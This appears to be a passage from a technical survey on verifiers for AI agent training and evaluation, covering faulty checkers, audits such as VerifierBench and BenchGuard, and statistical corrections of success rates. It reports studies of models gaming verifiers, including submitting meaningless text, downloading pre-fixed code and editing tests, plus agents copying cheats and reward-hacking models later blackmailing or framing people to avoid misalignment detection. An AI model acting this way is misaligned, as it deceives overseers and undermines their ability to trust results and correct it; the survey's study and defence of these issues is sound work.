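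The number of errors a faulty verifier made at the start of training was a poor predictor of how well the trained models performed. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, either above or below. The researchers then made it accept wrong answers on only one side. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the trained models were worse, apparently because the change pushed them towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

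Systematic false rejections were less harmful. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A model can't adapt this way if the checker rejects every attempt at a certain kind of task.

Using a correct checker at every tenth training step prevented most of the loss when a fault would otherwise have stopped progress early. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker at every second step. In most cases the model kept the habit but learned to combine it with correct work.

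### Exploited judges and ordinary gaps

Huang and colleagues' study of mathematics verifiers shows that a real verifier can have this problem too. The rules missed a larger share of correct answers when the answers came from stronger models. On the hardest mathematics dataset, they missed up to 22% of a strong model's correct answers. In general science, they missed more than 40%.

Huang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise correct answers that the rules had rejected. On a fixed test, training raised the share it recognised from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But when they used this verifier to reward another model during training, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while the quality of the answers fell, according to separate checks by GPT-4o. The model being trained had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the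 verifier accepted.

The original version of the verifier had similar weaknesses, but the model being trained didn't exploit them, perhaps because it wasn't capable enough to find them. Another trained verifier, which gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, resisted exploitation. Its rewards stayed within half a percentage point of GPT-4o's.

Some false acceptances do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on programming tests with known gaps to training on repaired tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed the results on new problems by only 0.2. The share of reward going to wrong code didn't grow during 800 training steps. Each gap was specific to one problem, so there was probably no general trick for the model to learn.

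Agents that repair software have more opportunities to exploit a faulty verifier, because they can use tools to look for a way around the task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that early in training, the agent sometimes downloaded a version of the software that already contained the fix, so the tests passed even though the agent hadn't worked out the repair. The developers assigned another agent to look for exploits, closed the gaps it found, and repeated the process until it found no more. This is a sensible precaution, though a more capable agent might find exploits that the searching agent missed.

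### Training on the attempts that pass

Filtering can spread errors even if the agent never trains against the verifier. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 10% of them. The verifier passes 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures:

- Correctly accepted: 90% of 100 successes = 90
- Wrongly accepted: 10% of 900 failures = 90

Suppose an agent succeeds on 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the verifier judges 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly. It accepts 90 successes and 90 failures, so half of the accepted examples are wrong. Accepting all 100 successes would help only slightly, because 90 of the 190 accepted examples would still be wrong. Reducing false acceptances from 10% to 1% would leave only 9 wrong examples among 99. When filtering training examples, it is therefore often worth using a stricter verifier and generating more attempts. However, a stricter verifier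 may consistently reject some valid methods, so the model is never trained on them.

A much smaller share of wrong examples can matter if they all teach the same trick. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It can solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the puzzle or its test. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which the filter couldn't detect because they were designed to pass.

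When Gupta and Joshi trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. They then took models that hadn't cheated, trained them on the filtered examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, went on to cheat in 80–90% of attempts at their peak, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated. The examples introduced the trick, and the faulty test then rewarded it. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering the examples by whether the model had really solved the puzzle prevented this.

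### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also behave worse in unrelated situations. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on exploitable coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar effect in an independent replication with Llama 3.3 70B.

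Jose and Stastny trained models on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told the models about ways to exploit them. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. The researchers then tested the models in scenarios unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned behaviour, and in another it could frame an employee to get its own role expanded. Misaligned behaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

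A faulty verifier may therefore be a safety problem as well as a cause of poor performance. However, the researchers deliberately made cheating easy to discover, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Another limitation is that language models assessed most of the behaviour.

How the training instructions describe cheating seems to affect whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes more broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that if the instructions described cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model still learned to cheat but didn't become more broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny confirmed this, although they note that another replication found no measurable benefit. They also tried training the model beforehand on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as helpful. The model then expressed approval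 of reward hacking when asked, but after learning to cheat it became even more misaligned than models that weren't trained on the documents.

Telling a model that cheating is acceptable doesn't fix the verifier, and the agent still doesn't do its task. Repairing the environment addresses both problems, since the models trained on a version without the exploits didn't learn to cheat.

### Cheating that spreads without training

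Agents can also pick up cheating from each other while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The experiments studied agents in use rather than in training. The models' weights never changed, so any effect came from what the agents read.

Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which every correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In the main experiments, which used GPT-5.6-luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

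The wrong verdict contributed to the copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But many agents copied cheats even when the verdict was right. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. The rejected code showed them a way to pass the faulty test, so hiding it might work better than labelling it, though Vaid didn't test this.

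A warning from an honest teammate worked best before the verifier had accepted a cheat. Among warned agents, 20% cheated after seeing an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% after seeing one marked as accepted.

The results varied by model. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw one. Newer models may also be less susceptible. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

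Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller (39% compared with 32%). The cheating might last longer if developers later trained models on the accepted work, but Vaid's experiments don't test that.

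## How can one tell whether a verifier is reliable?

The most direct way to test a verifier is to run it on attempts whose correct verdict the developer already knows. The developer can do this before any agent has tried the task. Estimating how often the verifier errs on real attempts is harder, because someone has to label those attempts and may mislabel some.

### A basic audit

A developer can audit a verifier in six steps:

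1. Run it on a known good solution, which should pass.
2. Run it on the untouched initial state, as if the agent had done nothing. This should fail, unless leaving everything alone is the right response.
3. Run it on valid variants that differ in wording, order and method wherever the task allows a choice.
4. Run it on corrupted work. Leave out a step, change the most important value or fake a success message.
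5. Repeat each run from the same starting state.
6. Remove one check from the verifier and run all the cases again. If no verdict changes, either the cases don't test that check or another check makes it redundant.

In the τ-bench task with Mei Davis's water bottle, for example, the checker compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

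| Attempt | Right verdict | Full checker | Without the message check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the return and gives both amounts | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Good attempt with an extra look-up | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Good attempt that says "54 dollars and 4 cents" | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| Records the exchange instead | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Records the return but gives only one amount | Fail | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
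| Records the return before Mei agrees | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |

The full checker wrongly accepts one attempt and wrongly rejects another. Without the message check, it accepts the attempt that gave only one amount, so that check does catch bad work. But removing checks could never have revealed that the checker doesn't test for Mei's consent, because there is no consent check to remove. The developer has to get that case from the shop's policy, which is why corrupted cases should come from the task and its rules rather than from the verifier's code.

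A small audit can miss a verifier's errors. If a verifier rejects 5% of valid work, it has a 36% chance of accepting all of 20 independently chosen valid variants. If it gives the wrong verdict on a case in a random 5% of runs, three runs on that case will reveal the inconsistency only about 14% of the time.

### VerifierBench's audit

Yin and colleagues audited the checkers of several existing benchmarks before using them as the standard in VerifierBench. They started with 267 tasks and gave each test case a label before running any verifier on it. The audit then applied six checks:

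- **Replay:** The benchmark's checker judges every case, and the researchers investigate any disagreement with the label.
- **Repeatability:** The checker has to give the same verdict when it judges a case again from the same starting state.
- **Provenance:** Each recorded verdict has to be linked to the exact case and version of the checker that produced it. Otherwise, old verdicts could remain in the results after someone repairs the checker.
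- **Input-label consistency:** Two cases that give the verifier identical information can't have opposite labels. If a verifier saw only Mei's database, for example, it couldn't tell a good attempt from one that gave her only one amount.
- **Trivial baselines:** The cases have to expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
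- **Mutation testing:** The researchers remove or weaken one check at a time, and at least one case has to receive a different verdict.

The audit excluded 45 tasks because of defects in the benchmarks' own materials. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because skipped tests counted as passes. Another task was to build a filter that removes harmful code from web pages. Its checker opened a page in a browser and passed the filter if no alert appeared, even if the browser had crashed or timed out. The last Terminal-Bench task received opposite verdicts on the same case in repeated runs.

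Five more exclusions came from BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, where the answer key conflicted with the rules on leaving out optional values. The other three came from SWE-bench. Its grading program misread the characters "<-" in the test output as a test result. It also gave full credit when a report contained no tests, so a code change that did nothing could pass.

The audit excluded 45 tasks, or 17% of the total, but most of them have the same fault. Outside Terminal-Bench, it excluded only 8 of 230 tasks, or 3.5%. The 17% figure is therefore weak evidence of how common defects are in other benchmarks.

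For the 222 remaining tasks, the researchers made 1,410 modified versions of the checkers, and the cases detected every modification. This is good evidence that the cases exercise the existing checks. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the verdicts are right, since the label and the checker could both rest on the same misreading of the task.

### BenchGuard

Running a verifier on test cases can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. A language model can look for such problems by reading all the materials for a task together. BenchGuard (Tu and colleagues, April 2026) does this, and it found the 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench.

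BenchGuard gives a model the task instruction, the reference solution, the checking code and the description of the software environment. The model works out what the task asks for, examines each of these materials in turn and then combines its findings. If one repair would fix two reported problems, it reports them as one. Each finding has to cite the relevant lines and include a severity and a confidence score. BenchGuard sorts defects into four categories with 14 subcategories:

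- errors in the reference solution, such as a wrong formula
- errors in the evaluation, such as a tolerance that is too strict
- errors in the instruction, such as a missing requirement
- errors in the environment, such as a missing program

In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instruction told the agent to analyse one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution used a different file. Of the 12 confirmed defects, seven were in instructions, four were in reference solutions and one was in the checking code. This suggests that many apparent verifier errors come from requirements the agent was never told about. But when a defect could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, BenchGuard attributes it to the instruction by default, so the split depends partly on that rule.

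BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. This count doesn't measure BenchGuard's overall accuracy, because the models had produced many more findings. It also can't show how many defects BenchGuard misses, because it includes only defects that BenchGuard found.

BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test. Experts had revised 17 of its 50 tasks, correcting 24 problems. Five models running BenchGuard together identified 20 of these problems, at a total cost of less than $15. The best single model identified 13. Requiring at least three models to agree reduced the number identified to 11, so a developer who wants fewer findings to review has to accept more missed problems.

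The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including duplicates. Tu and colleagues reviewed 272 that didn't match the experts' revisions and considered 24 strong candidates for real defects. These 24 came from only five problems. In one, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models noticed this, but the experts hadn't marked it. The review took less than an hour, so even a fairly low yield may be worth the effort.

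BenchGuard can also read programs that agents wrote for the task. These programs can reveal a reasonable reading of the task that its author didn't expect. On ScienceAgentBench, reading them raised the number of known defects that GPT-5.4 identified from 7 to 10. The researchers haven't yet tested BenchGuard on web or desktop benchmarks, where important parts of a task may exist only in the running software.

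### How far to trust human labels

For real attempts, the verdict treated as correct usually comes from a human annotator. Lù and colleagues found that annotators agreed 89.3% of the time, but they measured this for only one agent on one benchmark, and it could be lower elsewhere. At that rate of agreement, if annotators made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 6% of the time. A perfect verifier would then agree with one annotator's labels on only about 94% of attempts.

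Rosset and colleagues' outside annotators disagreed more often, on 22 of 106 tasks (a kappa of 0.57). By the same calculation, each annotator would be wrong about 12% of the time, and a perfect verifier would appear to be 88% accurate. Annotators probably share some mistakes, such as missing the same small detail, which comparing their labels can't reveal.

#### Correction or influence?

After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, these annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%). Of these changes, 33 brought them into agreement with the verifier, and 31 of those 33 were from success to failure.

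We can't tell from the direction of the changes whether the annotators were noticing real mistakes or deferring to the verifier. The verifier had failed about 91 of the 106 attempts, so an annotator who disagreed with it had usually passed an attempt that it failed. Most changes in the verifier's favour would therefore be from success to failure, whether or not the verifier was right.

One annotator's account suggests that the verifier helped correct a real mistake. A user wanted weekly house cleaning, and the agent selected a weekly filter on one platform but then recommended a cleaner from a different source, with no evidence that this cleaner offered weekly visits. The annotator had initially given the agent credit for the filter. The mistake can be checked in the screenshots, so the annotator could accept the verifier's point without trusting its judgment. But Rosset and colleagues quote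 only one annotator at length, and their examples don't show how typical such corrections were.

The explanations also left most disputes unresolved. Annotators disagreed with each other on 22 tasks before seeing them and 18 after. Kappa fell slightly, to 0.53, even though they agreed more often, because they marked fewer attempts as successes, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

At least some of the label changes were corrections, but we can't tell from the study what share were. To find out, the researchers could have shown some annotators the relevant screenshots without the verifier's verdict or explanation. Until someone does this, the original labels are a fairer test of how well the verifier agrees with independent people. The revised labels may still be more accurate for attempts where the verifier identified a specific error that others can confirm.

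### Correcting a reported success rate

A developer who knows how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake can estimate the agent's true success rate. Let p be the true rate and q the share of attempts that the verifier passes. TPR is the share of successes it passes, and FPR is the share of failures it passes. The reported rate combines the two kinds of pass:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives:

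p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a verifier passes 40% of attempts, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, the estimated actual success rate is (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 54%. The verifier rejected many more successful attempts than it accepted failed ones, so the reported 40% is too low.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval accounts for the uncertainty in TPR and FPR, which the developer has to estimate from labelled examples.

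This uncertainty can be large. Suppose the 40% comes from 500 attempts, and the developer estimated the error rates from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures. The 95% interval for the true success rate is then roughly 44% to 65%. The uncorrected interval, about 36% to 44%, is narrower but centred on the wrong number. Even with unlimited attempts, the corrected interval would still extend about 8 points either way, because the error rates would come from only 200 labels.

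Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few examples of each kind first, then using those results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, more labelled successes would help most, because uncertainty in TPR contributes more than uncertainty in FPR. The method assumes the human labels are correct, so it can't correct for annotators' mistakes.

The formula also requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. A very low reported rate can also be a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for failures in customers' transactions but caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported no failures in the main batch. The formula can't recover the true rate from this zero, because a judge that misses most failures could easily report none when many exist.

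The error rates also have to describe the same kind of verdict as the success rate being corrected. A developer can't use a judge's error rate on individual criteria to correct a success rate for whole tasks, because misjudging one criterion may or may not change the verdict on the task.

### When error rates differ between agents

Measuring a verifier's error rates once and using them for every agent would save a lot of labelling but can go wrong, as the results from Lù and colleagues show. On WebArena, the official rules had a TPR of 53.8% and an FPR of 8.9% across four agents. The table applies these shared rates to each agent.

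| Agent | Success rate according to the rules | After the shared correction | Success rate according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 48.7% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 37.3% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5% | 45.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

The correction brings three of the estimates closer to the experts' figures. But it moves Qwen's estimate from about 4 points too low to 13 points too high, because the rules had underestimated Qwen much less than they had underestimated Claude and GPT-4o. It also increases Qwen's false lead over GPT-4o from 4 points to almost 9. A shared correction cannot fix a wrong ranking, because it subtracts one number from every score and then divides every result by another.

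*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the problem is worse when TPR and FPR are close together. The formula divides by the difference between them, so a small difference magnifies any error. In one test, Mistral Large judged two other models' answers to biology questions. TPR and FPR differed by 0.38 for one model's answers and by only 0.09 for the other's. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate changes the estimate by about 11 points. On these questions, a comparison that used shared error rates confidently identified the wrong model as better.

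Fiedler recommends measuring the difference for each model and reporting it with the results. This requires labelled examples from every model, so sharing examples across models saves much less work. The test used exam questions, but the problem seems at least as likely with agents, since they can differ in how they do a task as well as in how they word an answer.

### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

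Some verifiers score an agent after every step, so a developer can stop an attempt that seems to be failing. But each check adds another chance of stopping a good attempt by mistake. If each of ten checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of good attempts would set off at least one.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, describe a way to limit this risk for the whole attempt. It works with any verifier that produces scores:

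1. The developer collects finished attempts, with the verifier's score after each step and a label for the final result.
2. Using some of these attempts, a simple statistical model learns how the scores differ between successes and failures. After each step, it estimates a ratio: how likely the scores so far would be in a failed attempt, divided by how likely they would be in a successful one.
3. Using the successful attempts among the rest, the method records the highest ratio each one reached and sets a threshold that few of them exceeded.
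4. If the ratio for a new attempt passes the threshold, the system stops the agent.

A ratio of 8 means the scores so far are eight times as likely in a failed attempt as in a successful one. An attempt sets off an alarm only if its highest ratio passes the threshold, so using the highest ratio from each attempt accounts for the repeated checks.

The developer chooses the maximum false alarm rate and the level of confidence that the threshold will meet it. For a limit of 5% with 95% confidence, step 3 needs at least 59 successful attempts. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. In the experiments, a few hundred labelled attempts were enough for the method to work well.

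Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several documents, they set the limit at 40%. The method stopped 78% of failing attempts and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores with the same nominal limit stopped 84% of failing attempts, but also 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the method saved only 16% of the tokens, while the share of problems solved fell considerably, from 57% to 49%.

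The guarantee assumes that new attempts resemble the labelled ones and that the labels are right. A new agent, a different mix of tasks or an updated verifier could invalidate the first assumption, much as differences between agents invalidate the shared correction. If the labels come from a faulty checker, the method limits false alarms only on attempts the checker would pass.

The limit on false alarms is also an average over all successful attempts. With a 5% limit, the system could stop every attempt that uses one unusual but valid method, if such attempts make up less than 5% of successes. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so if a verifier's scores contain no useful information, the system can meet the limit by letting almost every failure continue. A developer who worries more about missed failures can reverse the test and limit those instead, but then has no guarantee about how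 many good attempts the system stops.
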